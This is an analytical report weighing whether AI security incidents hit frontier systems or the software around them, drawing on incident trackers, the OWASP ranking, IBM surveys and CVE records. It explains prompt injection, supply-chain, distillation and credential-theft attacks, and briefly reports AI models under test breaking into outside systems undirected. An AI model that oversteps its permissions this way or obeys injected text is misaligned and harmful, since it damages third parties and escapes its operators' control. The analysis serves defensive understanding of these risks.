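# Whether AI-related cybersecurity incidents mostly target frontier systems or the software around them

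## What counts as an AI security incident, and where the frontier system ends

AI security is the branch of computer security that studies how outsiders steal AI systems, break into them or turn them against their users, and how defenders can prevent this. It became a practical concern for ordinary organisations once they began connecting large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to their own mail, databases and code. Attackers have two broad kinds of target. One is the frontier system, which is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with its weights and the infrastructure on which its developer trains and serves it. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them can run it.) The other is the surrounding software, meaning the libraries, gateways, plug-ins, applications and servers through which everyone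 else uses AI. Governments and companies need to know where incidents occur to decide which target to guard first. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an incident and where one draws the line between the two targets.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI, defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model at the cutting edge of capability, often produced with very large amounts of computing. It distinguishes the model, a trained artefact, from a system, which is the model built into an application with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. A frontier system in the security sense is narrower, and extends only as far as the developer's own machines, excluding the applications that customers build.

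### One request on its way to the model

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the firm's claims assistant to read a customer's last three emails and draft a reply. The application receives the request, checks who the clerk is and adds the firm's standing instructions. To read the emails, it needs a tool, in this case a connection to the mailbox. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. Many such connections follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a format for its inputs. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, points out that the model treats the description as trusted text, so a malicious description can steer the model's behaviour.

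Next, a library (code that the firm's programmers downloaded instead of writing) puts the request into the form that the model's provider expects. The library passes it to an AI gateway, which routes requests to several providers and holds the firm's access keys for all of them. Only then does the request leave the company and reach the provider's interface, usually called an API, where the provider's software checks the key and meters the use. The model runs behind this interface. Its weights are stored as files, and the whole system sits in a data centre with its own chips and network.

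The trip happens at least twice. The first answer is a request to use the mail tool. The application fetches the emails and sends their text to the model by the same route, and the second answer is the draft. By then, text written by a stranger has reached the model, which matters for the attacks described below.

When a developer hosts its own model, the frontier system begins at the developer's interface. Of the components in the chain, this is the first that the developer runs and the first whose compromise might bring an attacker closer to the weights or to other customers' data. Everything before it belongs to the insurer or its suppliers.

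Yang and colleagues divide the stack differently, into four layers, to work out which kind of test finds which kind of flaw. The infrastructure layer includes programs for running models on one's own machine, such as Ollama, and its typical flaw is a server that someone left open. Their example in the tool layer is a coding error that lets an outsider run commands through an MCP server. An agent that can be persuaded to reveal its hidden instructions has a flaw in the behaviour layer, and a model that answers a disguised request for weapons instructions has one in the model layer. Their scanner has more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components, which indicates how much surrounding software there is to attack but not how often anyone attacks it.

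### Incidents, vulnerabilities, exposures and demonstrations

The insurer's gateway can illustrate four terms that people often use loosely. A bug in its code that could let an outsider read the stored keys is a vulnerability, and it may receive a CVE number in the public catalogue of software flaws. If an administrator leaves the gateway's control panel reachable from the internet, that is an exposure. If a researcher sets up her own copy and shows that the bug reveals the keys, that is a demonstration. All three can exist for years without an incident, which happens when somebody compromises a real system or harms its data or service, for example by stealing the insurer's keys.

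A count of one category is easily mistaken for a count of another. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the security company Apiiro had found 1,122 public copies of a settings file from the coding assistant Claude Code that each held at least one secret, such as a password or key. Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets still worked, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. The figure is a count of exposures, and the number of incidents that followed is unknown and may be very small. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI, mixes categories. Its entries for a single week of August 2026 include laboratory attacks and proofs of concept alongside a Meta model's break-in to a real outside service during a test, so a total would combine different kinds of event. The distinction can also matter legally. Legal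 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises company lawyers to establish whether a researcher only demonstrated a flaw or entered systems without permission.

Official definitions of an AI incident differ. The OECD, whose definitions the European Union has borrowed, reserves the term for events in which harm occurred. Its public monitor therefore lists *Armadin Raises $189.9M to Develop Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Platform* (OECD, 2026), an entry about warnings of AI-driven attacks, as a "hazard". Other definitions include harm that might have happened, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies this inconsistency across the field. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) adopts an ISO standard's definition of an "attack" as any attempt to steal, damage or gain unauthorised access to an asset. A failed break-in is therefore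 an attack but not an incident under the OECD's definition, so a count of attacks will normally be higher than a count of incidents.

### Target, tool and intruder

In a security incident, AI can be the target, the attacker's tool, or an intruder that acts without anyone telling it to. Only incidents where AI is the target bear directly on whether attackers prefer frontier systems or the software around them. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a phishing email to a bank's customers, for example, the target is the bank, not the chatbot.

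Attackers can use AI without targeting an AI system. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) describes the public record *AI Hacking Incidents* as a list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or there are credible reports of suspected use. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 attacks: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 so far. (Miessler's newsletter of the next day gives 286; the total changes as he adds and corrects entries.) He grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. Only 57 cases are sourced to two or more independent publishers, and the site carries a warning that it counts what people noticed and wrote up.

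It is a useful record of AI as a tool, but it does not measure attacks on AI. The earliest entry, from April 2023, concerns a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and other deepfake frauds follow. Some entries do involve attacks on AI. A few concern "LLMjacking", in which thieves run up usage on somebody else's paid access to a model, and one concerns an agent that attackers fed fraudulent prompts. A single operation can also both use AI and target it. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a thief who built a scanner with AI coding tools and then used it to collect exposed keys, including keys for AI providers.

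Mixing the roles in a count can change the frontier share even when attacks on AI have not changed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher has collected 20 real attacks on AI systems, of which 5 hit a frontier developer, so the frontier share is 25 percent. She then adds all 289 entries from Miessler's record as "AI security incidents", assuming that none duplicates her own. If she files them as attacks on something other than a frontier system, the share falls to 5 in 309, or below 2 percent. If she instead counts the 119 entries that name an AI model as "involving" a frontier system, the share rises to 124 in 309, or 40 percent.

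The unit of counting can also differ. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of accounts may not match the number of attacks, since one person may open several accounts. The OECD monitor, by contrast, has a single entry, OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), for a security company's report on a whole year of attacks. That entry classifies AI as both tool and target.

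AI models have only recently become intruders themselves. During 2026, models under test at several AI companies got into real outside systems without any criminal directing them. The AI Incident Database's *ai agent systems* listing identifies OpenAI as the developer and deployer of the models in one such case, which places it on the side that caused the damage. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that these events fit badly into security statistics because security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a system and an operator who is harmed. They treat such cases as outside their main subject.

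How much of the work the AI did is a separate matter from who directed it. Miessler's record classifies attacks by the AI's share of the work, with 25 that the AI "ran on its own", 67 that were semi-autonomous and 197 in which it assisted a human. In Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, agents did nearly all the hacking of more than 100 companies' websites, but AI was still a tool because a person had directed the agents at those sites.

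### Where an attacker gets in and what the attacker wants

The entry point is the component through which an attacker first gets in. The objective is the asset the attacker is after, which may be elsewhere. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers who used compromised AI software as an entry point and then tried to move into the victims' wider networks, in some cases for ransom. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes the same distinction, listing 19 attacker objectives separately from 40 techniques.

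Three types of attack come up constantly in the evidence:

- Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The model receives its operator's orders and the material it should work on as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. A sentence planted in a customer's email could make the insurer's assistant forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.
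- A supply-chain attack compromises a component that many others install or trust, in order to reach them. If someone tampers with a widely used gateway library, malicious code sits in the path of every request at every firm that installs the update.
- A distillation attack consists of querying a model at scale, against its provider's terms, and training a copy of its abilities on the answers. The attacker never touches the weights. In the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that such attacks typically use legitimate access and that the risk falls on developers and service providers, hardly at all on ordinary users.

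Pustozerova and colleagues argue that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks optimised against the model itself, because the ordinary methods are cheaper and more reliable. Their argument is based on research from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the agents that companies have connected since.

### Four readings of the same question

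Whether incidents mostly target frontier systems can be a question about where attackers get in, what they want, whose systems they break into, or who bears the loss. An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A freight company runs a gateway and leaves its configuration file readable from the internet. A thief copies the key for a frontier model from the file and sends 400,000 questions through the provider's interface over three weeks, keeping the answers to train a rival model.

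| Reading | Question | The freight company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Which component let the attacker in? | The gateway: surrounding software |
| Objective | Which asset did the attacker want? | The model's abilities: frontier system |
| Owner | Whose system did the attacker compromise? | The freight company's |
| Loss | Who is worse off, and by how much? | The freight company by the bill, the developer by whatever the copy is worth |

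The reading by loss is the hardest to apply. The freight company's loss at least appears on an invoice. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes a startup founder whom thieves left with $449 in charges for Anthropic and OpenAI services. The developer's loss appears on no invoice and depends on how good the rival model becomes. The developer even earns money on the stolen queries if the freight company pays. If the thief only wanted free use of a chatbot, the entry point and the owner would stay the same, but the developer would lose almost nothing.

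Published categories also divide this case. Hurel and colleagues list credential compromise and capability reconstruction as separate risks, but this theft involves both. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* covers the extraction of a model through its answers. It excludes the theft of a model through a hacked network device, on the grounds that such a theft does not interfere with the model's training, inputs or outputs. A count based on that definition would include the freight company case but omit the theft of a model's weights through a hacked device.

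### Cases on the boundary

Prompt injection is hard to classify because the weakness is in the model but the harm comes through an application. The malicious text arrives in an email or web page fetched by the surrounding software, so classifying the incident by entry point would place it in that software. But the developer could reduce the risk by training the model to resist such text, and an insurer using the assistant could reduce it by requiring a clerk to approve anything the assistant sends. An incident record with only one field for "what failed" forces a choice between the model and the software that the facts do not support.

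Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run such an open-weight model on a private server. The operator controls everything from the application down to the machine, and users don't go through the developer's interface. An intruder has no need to steal weights that are free to download, unless the operator has trained the model further on private data, but can gain computing power, access to the data passing through, or the chance to tamper with the model. The server therefore counts as surrounding software, however capable the model on it. However, an attacker who altered the weights on the developer's own training cluster before publication would have compromised a frontier system and, through it, everyone who downloaded the model.

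Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come from frontier developers but run on customers' computers, with the customers' permissions. Counting incidents by manufacturer would attribute the leaked settings files to Anthropic, whose program saved the secrets, while counting by owner would attribute them to the customers, who clicked "don't ask again" and then published the files. For most purposes it makes more sense to class the assistants by function, as surrounding software, because a flaw in one exposes a programmer's machine without bringing the attacker any closer to the model's weights, unless the programmer works for the frontier developer.

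## What incident collections and surveys of organisations show

The best-known ranking of security risks in AI applications is the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that draws up such lists for programmers. Earlier versions relied entirely on a vote among practitioners. For the third version, released in August 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents, so it looks like a good source on where attackers strike.

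### The records behind the OWASP ranking

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, described the method to ReversingLabs, which sells supply-chain security software. His team took records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639, or 86 percent, had enough detail to classify. The final ranking gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leaders did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of practitioners.

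Many of the 7,714 records are probably not incidents in which a real system was compromised or harmed. A typical entry in a vulnerability database describes a bug in some version of a program, often with no information about whether anyone has exploited it. OWASP (2026) nonetheless refers to thousands of "real-world AI security incidents" in its announcement. The harm database probably didn't supply most of the records if it is similar in size to the AI Incident Database, from which *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) extracted 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. The rest would then be entries for flaws, and each flaw gets one entry whether nobody ever exploited it or thieves used it to rob a hundred companies.

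The harm database raises a different problem, because it includes failures that involve no attack. On the incident records alone, misinformation ranked near the top of the list, although voters had put it near the bottom. OWASP uses the word for a wrong or misleading answer that a person or program then acts on, and in most such cases nobody has attacked anything. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A ranking by number of records can't support a claim about expense, but Mend.io is right that there is usually no attacker. Anyone who wants to know what attackers target has to exclude these records first.

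OWASP's own selection of important cases is far smaller. Claw Times reports that its round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026 covered eight major incidents. In one of them, attackers used Claude to prepare a break-in at Mexican government agencies, so AI was the tool and not the target.

Even a collection of confirmed break-ins, sorted into OWASP's ten categories, would not show what share targeted frontier systems, because the categories describe types of failure rather than parts of the stack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), from a French-language security site, describes how OWASP arranges them in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points: prompt injection, the supply chain and the poisoning of data or models. The middle ring holds amplifiers, such as an agent with too many permissions, and the centre holds the impacts, which are leaked data, runaway costs and misinformation.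 If a planted email makes the insurer's assistant forward a mailbox, the entry point is prompt injection, the amplifier is the assistant's ability to send mail without being asked, and the impact is the leaked mail. The event fits three categories, but none of them shows whether the model was run by a frontier developer or by the insurer on its own server.

The list also leaves out much of what a frontier developer has to protect. It covers models as components inside an application, as Help Net Security notes, so a break-in at a developer's training cluster falls outside it, however serious. The list does include copying a model's abilities by querying it, but under "unbounded consumption", a category that also includes service outages and inflated bills.

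### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, and it kept first place in the OWASP top ten. It would have missed the list on raw incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports from the OWASP document. Prompt injection is the risk on the list that most directly exploits a weakness in the model, so if it really is rare, attackers are mostly getting in some other way.

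OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". It argues that teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clean cases reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. This argument has some merit, since a bank whose filters stop 10,000 planted instructions a month would have no incident to report. Invicti, which sells web-security testing, goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and treats the low count as proof that the defences are working.

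This is not proof, because the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection, if victims seldom noticed it, or if successful cases were recorded under another heading. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of attempts or a comparison between well-defended and badly defended companies, which a collection of recorded failures doesn't contain.

Some evidence fits poorly with defence as the main cause. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than the models are learning to detect them. If so, successful cases should be accumulating. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet the vote and the incident data agree on leaks. This may be because a leak is an impact, which is recorded however the attacker got in, while an injection is only one way in. If that explains the difference,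 classification matters as much as defence. When the insurer's assistant leaks a mailbox, the victim sees and reports the leak, and a classifier may well file it as one. If ordinary methods are cheaper for attackers, as Pustozerova and colleagues argue, the injection count would also be low even without any help from defenders.

The weighting alone may not explain why prompt injection stayed first. Invicti says that the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both ranked it second, a weighted average of the two ranks gives it a score of 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which would put it behind. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, perhaps vote totals in which prompt injection was far ahead, or adjusted for the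 defence effect. Either way, prompt injection's first place reflects practitioners' fears, which may be justified but which the incident data do not support.

### Collections that mix flaws, tests and attacks

A public dataset called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which its maintainer publishes under the name emmanuelgjr, suggests how a collection gets to this size. It also has more than 7,000 entries and draws on the same kinds of database, though there is no evidence that OWASP used it. Under its public rules, an entry can be a real break-in, a published vulnerability, an attack that researchers demonstrated, or a finding that a security researcher released after attacking a system to test it. The maintainer even adds one entry for every test routine in garak, a program from the chip company Nvidia that checks language models for weaknesses, although a test routine is a piece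 of code and doesn't record harm to anyone.

The rules for removing duplicates distort the count in the other direction, because the software merges entries that share a CVE number. If thieves used one gateway flaw to rob 300 companies in separate break-ins, the dataset would have a single entry for all 300, the same as for a flaw that was found and fixed without any break-in. Users can filter the entries with a field that separates real-world cases from research and vulnerability disclosures, but the total includes all of them.

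The incident tracker of the vendor PointGuard AI is small enough to sort by hand. It has 100 entries dated from 28 January to 30 September 2026, each with a short description. Sorting them by those descriptions gives the following:

| What the entry describes | Entries |
|---|---|
| Flaws, research findings and demonstrations | 69 |
| Attacks on AI systems, the software around them or their suppliers | 14 |
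| AI agents that got into outside systems without an attacker directing them | 6 |
| Accidents without an attacker | 5 |
| Secrets or data left open to outsiders | 5 |
| An attack with AI-written malware on ordinary servers | 1 |

Attacks would not make up most of the tracker under any reasonable sorting, though another reader might classify a handful of entries differently. For instance, researchers who got into the consulting firm McKinsey's AI platform could access 46.5 million real chat messages, which is more than a demonstration usually involves. Two entries from the spring may also describe the same poisoned software package.

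The severity scores don't separate laboratory attacks from real ones either. PointGuard AI gives 7.3 out of 10 to laboratory attacks on agents that investigate computer faults, and 7.2 to a malicious tool for OpenAI's Codex that stole programmers' login tokens for a month.

After the sorting, 14 attacks remain, and a frontier model was the objective in two. In one, a small group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through another company's systems. In the other, somebody sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning, and Google blocked the attempt. If the attacks are classified by entry point, only the Gemini case counts, because the group that reached Mythos used a contractor's credentials. A broader count, covering any attack on a frontier model or on a service of a company that trains one, adds a third case, in which attackers talked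 Meta's account-recovery chatbot into handing over up to 20,225 Instagram accounts. The frontier share is therefore 7 percent by entry point, 14 percent by objective and 21 percent by the broader count. None of these figures deserves much confidence, because there are only 14 cases and a company that sells protection for AI applications picked them, but frontier systems are a minority in all three counts.

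The tracker is also relevant to OWASP's defence effect. Fifteen of the 100 descriptions mention prompt injection by name. Only one of these describes a real campaign, in which malicious packages contained injected instructions to mislead AI-based malware scanners. The other 14 describe flaws or demonstrations. Prompt injection therefore appears often in public lists, but nearly all the cases come from researchers. Strong defences at companies might explain why attackers so rarely appear in these cases, but not why researchers keep succeeding against widely used products.

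MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, distinguishes tests from attacks more carefully. Its *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, each labelled "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", the last meaning that attackers have used it for real. Acquiring publicly available AI material is a realized technique, but collecting datasets specifically is only demonstrated, and reading a company's technical blog to prepare an attack is only feasible. The labels help show which dangers are more than theoretical. They don't show how often attackers use a technique, because a single real use is enough for "realized". They also don't show where attacks happen. ATLAS marks techniques as applying to predictive, generative or agentic AI, and each of those can run at a frontier developer or a small business. Its definition of access to a model covers everything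 from full knowledge of the model's internals to the use of a product that contains a model.

### What academic researchers could collect

AI security incidents were hard to find a few years ago. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with cases they had gathered themselves and found only 32. They complained that published reports usually omit crucial facts about the company and its application, which makes it impossible to work out what the attackers wanted. Many of the 32 incidents happened because the victims had not followed established good practice in security and privacy. Grosse and colleagues thought access control might help against attacks aimed directly at the AI. Their collection is weak evidence about the present distribution of incidents because it predates the agents and tool connections that companies have since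 installed, but it does show that ordinary negligence was already a common cause before then.

Piao and colleagues had far more material but asked a different question, whether AI companies' rules for accepting reports of flaws match what goes wrong in practice. They started with 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the research firm Gartner and 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database. After removing duplicates and labelling each incident by type of risk, they could link 320 incidents to 47 of the vendors.

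Most public incidents in the study concern content safety, meaning output that a model should not have produced, so the 320 are not a count of attacks on 47 companies. The AI Incident Database accepts many kinds of harm, including discrimination and misinformation. A chatbot that insults a customer can count as an incident there even if no one broke into a system.

The study's classification of vendors also obscures whether an attack targeted a model or the software around it. Each company gets one category, and a firm that trains foundation models always counts as a model provider, even if it also sells a coding assistant. This suits a study of company policies, since a company usually has one policy, but it is poorly suited to locating attacks. An attack through a flaw in OpenAI's coding assistant would be listed under a model provider, while an attack through the same flaw in a small startup's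 assistant would be listed under an application company.

### Surveys of organisations that suffered a breach

Surveys ask companies directly, so they don't depend on news reports and databases. The most widely quoted one is an annual study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out for IBM. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports that in the 2025 edition, 13 percent of 600 organisations, or about 78, had suffered a breach involving their AI models or applications. According to IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 97 percent of those with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for their AI systems.

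In the next edition, from July 2026, more than 20 percent of organisations had a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the sample as 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries, so at least 120 of them had such a breach. Of these, 92 percent lacked adequate access controls, slightly less than in the previous edition. The samples in the two editions were not random, which limits what can be concluded from the rise from 13 to 20 percent, even though chance would rarely produce such a rise between random samples. Companies also had more AI to attack in 2026 than a year earlier.

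Every organisation in the sample had suffered a data breach, so the 20 percent is a share of breached companies, not of all companies. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year, 20 percent of breached companies is 2 percent of all companies. IBM's announcement also leads with a different figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled". Those were mostly deepfake impersonations and AI-assisted malware, where AI was the attacker's tool, so a hurried reader could mistakenly add the two figures together.

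The figure on access controls is hard to interpret because it has no comparison group. It would be strong evidence that such controls help prevent AI breaches if companies with good controls were common and rarely had one, but no evidence if 92 percent of the companies without an AI breach also lacked them. In the 2025 edition, 63 percent of the 600 organisations had no AI governance policies, which hints that weak management of AI was widespread.

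Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, writes that the problem rarely starts with the model itself. He supports this with the finding that attackers entered about one in five affected companies through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service, all of which belong to the surrounding software or the ordinary infrastructure beneath it. But that is only about 24 of 120 companies, and the figure doesn't show how attackers got into the other 96. The result is consistent with most breaches having begun in the surrounding software, but also with many having begun with a manipulated model.

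Joos also reports that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open-source or a proprietary model. This is weak evidence that the software is usually the weak spot, because if the model were, some difference between models would be expected. The result would fit equally well if both kinds of model are about as easy to fool. The 2025 edition provides more direct evidence, as it found that supply-chain compromise was the most common cause of AI security incidents, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

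The surveys give more detail on what attackers take. ASIS International reports that attackers obtained customers' personal data in 65 percent of breaches of "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, compared with 53 percent of breaches worldwide. They obtained intellectual property in 40 percent, compared with 33 percent worldwide. Neither category counts models separately. The figures look like ordinary data theft through a new kind of software, as one would expect at companies that have many customer records and no frontier model.

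This evidence can't show much about attacks on frontier developers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a sample of 602 organisations would include one or two of them at best, too few to noticeably change the averages. IBM's percentages could stay almost the same even in a year when thieves copied the weights of three leading models.

### How an attack becomes a record

An attack appears in a collection only if it succeeds, someone notices it, someone makes it public, and a collector finds it. Cases drop out at every step, and the rate may differ between frontier developers and everyone else.

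A successful attack on surrounding software is often easy to notice. For example, a company whose access key has been stolen sees the charges on its bill. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, and a distillation attack can look like heavy use by an ordinary customer. However, frontier developers employ security teams that watch for such attacks, while a freight company with an open gateway may have no such team. It isn't clear which group notices more of the attacks against it.

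Disclosure is also uneven. Unless the law requires a report, a company that notices a break-in can keep quiet, and a frontier developer may want to because of how investors, customers and governments could react. According to PointGuard AI's tracker, Google disclosed in September 2026, only after journalists had asked, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Google was not the victim, but the case shows that a developer can know of an incident for months before anyone compiling incidents does. Outsiders who find a flaw may also have no clear way to report it. Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of the 264 vendors they examined.

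The collection method also affects which incidents appear. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* gathers CVE entries automatically using 56 search terms. This favours downloadable libraries and tools, because a flaw that a developer fixes on its own servers often never gets a CVE number. Collections built from news reports have the opposite bias, because a small theft at OpenAI would be widely reported, while a larger one at a regional insurer might not be.

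Multiplying the chances of detection, disclosure and collection gives the chance that a successful attack is recorded. If victims notice 80 percent of attacks, somebody publishes a quarter of those, and collectors find half of what is published, the chance is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Dividing the number of recorded incidents by this chance estimates the total number of successful attacks.

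An invented example shows how much unequal disclosure could distort the frontier share. A collection contains 95 incidents in surrounding software and 5 at frontier developers, a frontier share of 5 percent. If half of all incidents in surrounding software become public but only 5 percent of those at frontier developers do, and collectors find every public incident, the 95 reports represent 190 real incidents and the 5 reports represent 100. The actual frontier share is then 100 out of 290, or 34 percent, nearly seven times the share in the collection.

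The bias depends only on the ratio between the two rates. In the example, incidents in surrounding software are ten times as likely to become public as incidents at frontier developers. That ratio would have to exceed 19 for frontier developers to account for more than half of the real incidents, since 5 × 19 = 95. A ratio that high is a lot to assume, though perhaps not absurd if intelligence services are stealing from developers without being noticed. If press attention instead makes frontier incidents five times as likely to become public, the true frontier share is about 1 percent.

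The same calculation for PointGuard AI's tracker gives a smaller margin. It has 2 attacks aimed at a frontier model and 12 others, so the two groups would be equal if the others were six times as likely to be disclosed. A moderate difference in disclosure therefore wouldn't overturn the finding that most attacks hit the surrounding software, but such a small sample can't rule out a difference large enough to do so.

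### Incidents per target

Far more organisations use AI than build frontier models. If the 95 reported incidents are spread over 100,000 organisations that use AI, each has 0.00095 incidents on average, or roughly one for every thousand organisations. If the other 5 are spread over 10 frontier developers, each developer has 0.5. In this example, a frontier developer has on average more than 500 times as many reported incidents as an organisation that uses AI, even though developers account for only one report in twenty. With the disclosure rates from the previous example, the estimates rise to 0.0019 incidents per organisation using AI and 10 per developer, a ratio of more than 5,000.

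Both descriptions of the example are correct. "Most incidents happen in surrounding software" refers to the total number of incidents, and "frontier developers are under much heavier attack" refers to the average number per target. A claim that incidents "mostly target" one or the other is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which measure is meant.

Counting victims instead of attacks can change these rates substantially, even if only one attack has many victims. Suppose one of the 95 incidents was a supply-chain attack on a gateway library, and 2,000 of the 100,000 organisations installed the poisoned version. Counting attacks still gives 95, but counting victims gives 2,094, assuming one victim for each of the other 94 attacks. The rate among these organisations rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50, and the frontier developers' share of all victims falls from 5 percent to about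 0.25 percent. The developers' rate stays at 0.5, so the average developer is about 24 times as likely as the average user to be a victim, instead of 500 times.

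## What vulnerability records and developers' security reports show

Each entry in the CVE catalogue describes a flaw in a named product, which makes the catalogue more orderly than most collections of incidents. Analysts can use it to see which kinds of software have the most known flaws. But it is less useful for judging frontier systems, because it covers software that people install more fully than models that developers host.

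### How a flaw gets a number

The CVE Program began in 1999. MITRE maintains it with backing from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the programme's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe it as voluntary and community-driven. Organisations called numbering authorities, many of them software makers, assign the CVE numbers that identify flaws. Under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each authority describes which flaws it handles, and authorities of last resort typically have a broader scope.

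Suppose a researcher finds that version 2.3 of the insurer's gateway reveals the stored keys to anyone who sends a malformed request. She reports this to the authority that covers the gateway, which may be the gateway's maker. If the authority decides that this is a vulnerability, it assigns a number and publishes a record with a description and public references. The record usually names the affected versions, so the insurer's administrator can see that version 2.3 is affected and install 2.4.

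Requesting a CVE number is voluntary. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) notes that the catalogue covers publicly known flaws, and that the programme doesn't expect organisations to submit flaws they discover internally. If the gateway maker's own programmer had found the bug, she could have fixed it in version 2.4 without a CVE record.

A vulnerability record is much less useful for a hosted model, because the provider repairs the model for all its customers at once. Customers have nothing to install and may not know that anything changed. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, note that providers can change a served model on their own initiative. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no earlier version to return to and no public list of changes.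 That example concerns performance, but a security fix or a new weakness could also arrive without customers knowing.

Flaws in hosted AI services sometimes get CVE numbers. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) lists one for a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. But providers have less reason to request a number when customers don't need it to protect themselves.

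### Why model weaknesses fit the catalogue badly

*Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues) argues that the CVE system would often be a poor fit for attacks on models even if providers announced every change. The system works well for flaws that are mistakes in inspectable code, can be fixed, and belong to an identifiable component. Attacks on models often exploit weaknesses that meet none of these conditions.

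Companies keep their models and training data confidential, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a reported weakness. The weakness may also have no fix. Researchers who report an ordinary bug give the maker an agreed period to repair it before they publish, but that period serves little purpose if no repair is possible. The cause can also be hard to locate, since it could be polluted training data, weights reused from another model, or code.

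Model weaknesses are also very general, which makes them hard to catalogue. An evasion attack, in which someone alters an input to change a model's output, can affect almost any model, and there are often dozens or even hundreds of ways to alter the input. A catalogue would need either one entry covering nearly every model or a separate entry for every altered input that works. Bieringer and colleagues therefore want an independent body to collect reports that focus on which weaknesses attackers exploit and that include details of the model and its use.

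They conclude that adapting existing reporting methods is "doomed to fail", which seems too strong. The Copilot entry shows that the catalogue can record prompt injection when the weakness affects a particular product whose maker can restrict what the injected text can do. But their argument explains why such entries are uncommon. They also accept that ordinary cybersecurity incidents are currently more common than attacks on the AI itself.

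According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's AI working group has drafted guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and it emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Nvidia made a similar argument in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. Assigning numbers this way may be sensible for a catalogue meant to get software updated. However, if numbering authorities assign a model's weakness to the application around it, the CVE catalogue cannot serve as independent evidence that the weaknesses are in applications.

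Frontier developers may soon add to the imbalance. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give them a role as finders of vulnerabilities, because their models may discover flaws faster than the existing process can handle. Most of those flaws will presumably be in other people's software.

### TrendAI's count of 6,086 flaws

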